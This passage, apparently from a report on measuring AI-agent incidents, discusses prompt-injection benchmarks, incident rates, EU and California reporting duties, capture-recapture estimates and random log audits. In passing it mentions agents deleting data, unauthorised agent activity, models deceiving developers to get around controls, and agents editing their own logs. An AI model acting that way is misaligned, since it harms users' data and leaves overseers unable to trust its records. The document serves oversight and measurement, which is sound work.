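The larger omission is failure without an attacker. To cover this, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, with no malicious content. To test the deletion claim, testers could give an agent two tables with nearly identical names, or interrupt a data transfer halfway and ask the agent to tidy up.

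InjecAgent was designed to test hidden instructions, so a good score doesn't show that an agent is safe in general. The comparison also doesn't show how many tests each gap deserves. The registry has 92 safety failures and 110 attacks or attempts in the wild, but those numbers reflect what people published, so a test designer has no reason to copy the ratio.

### Turning counts into rates

To calculate a rate, graders need the number of runs and the number of incidents among them, including unreported ones. AI developers and the companies that use agents already hold much of the usage data. A useful release would break down runs by model version, the agent's permissions and whether a human approved its actions. A deletion rate should exclude runs in which the agent could not have deleted anything, because including them would understate the rate. Long runs give an agent more chances to go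 wrong than short ones, so a rate per hour or per action is sometimes fairer than a rate per run.

Reporting duties raise the chance that an incident reaches someone who can count it. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities, but not to the public. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act takes effect in stages, so a grader should check which duties applied on the date of an incident.

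Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths and injuries that result from stolen models or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

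These thresholds leave out most of the incidents a grader would want to count. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody, so it would not qualify in California, and an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk category. The public also can't count reports that only an authority sees. Regulators could partly fix this by publishing anonymous totals alongside the number of runs from each company.

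A new reporting duty can change how safely companies operate and how informative their reports are, as well as how many they file. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries became less common once the law made operators include safety records in their financial filings. They also describe how the link between companies' warnings about computer security and later breaches weakened after US guidance in 2011 led companies to issue such warnings whatever their exposure. If a regulator punished late reports of AI incidents but never pointless ones, companies might report everything, and the count would be a poor measure of danger. Aviation relies partly on incentives instead, with the FAA offering limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days.

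Comparing two lists of incidents can sometimes show how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer's staff find 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the staff's 40, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, there were 30 / 0.3, or 100, in total. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 remain undiscovered. The method works only if the two searches are independent. When outsiders follow up what the developer has announced, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. The 115 duplicates that Kumar and colleagues merged therefore cannot show how many events the registry lacks.

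Random audits of logs are the most direct remedy, because they do not depend on anyone noticing or reporting an incident. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs in a year and the public learns of 200 incidents. An independent auditor reads the logs of 3,000 randomly chosen runs and finds six incidents. That is a rate of 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.44 per cent, so the year probably contained between 9,000 and 44,000 incidents. The public therefore learned of roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent of them. The auditor can now estimate both missing quantities in the formula, the incident rate per run and the chance that an incident is reported.

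Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for incidents. A search that large may find far more incidents than a sample would, and the affected organisations need to hear about them. But staff who follow leads look hardest where they expect trouble, so the share of bad runs among those they read would overstate the overall rate. A random sample of the same logs could give an estimate of that rate long before the full search ends.

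If one run in a million goes wrong, a random sample of 3,000 runs will almost certainly contain no failures. To look for failures this rare, auditors can sample more heavily from the runs in which an agent had permission to do serious damage, then weight the results so that those runs do not count for more than their share. Auditors also need logs that agents cannot edit.
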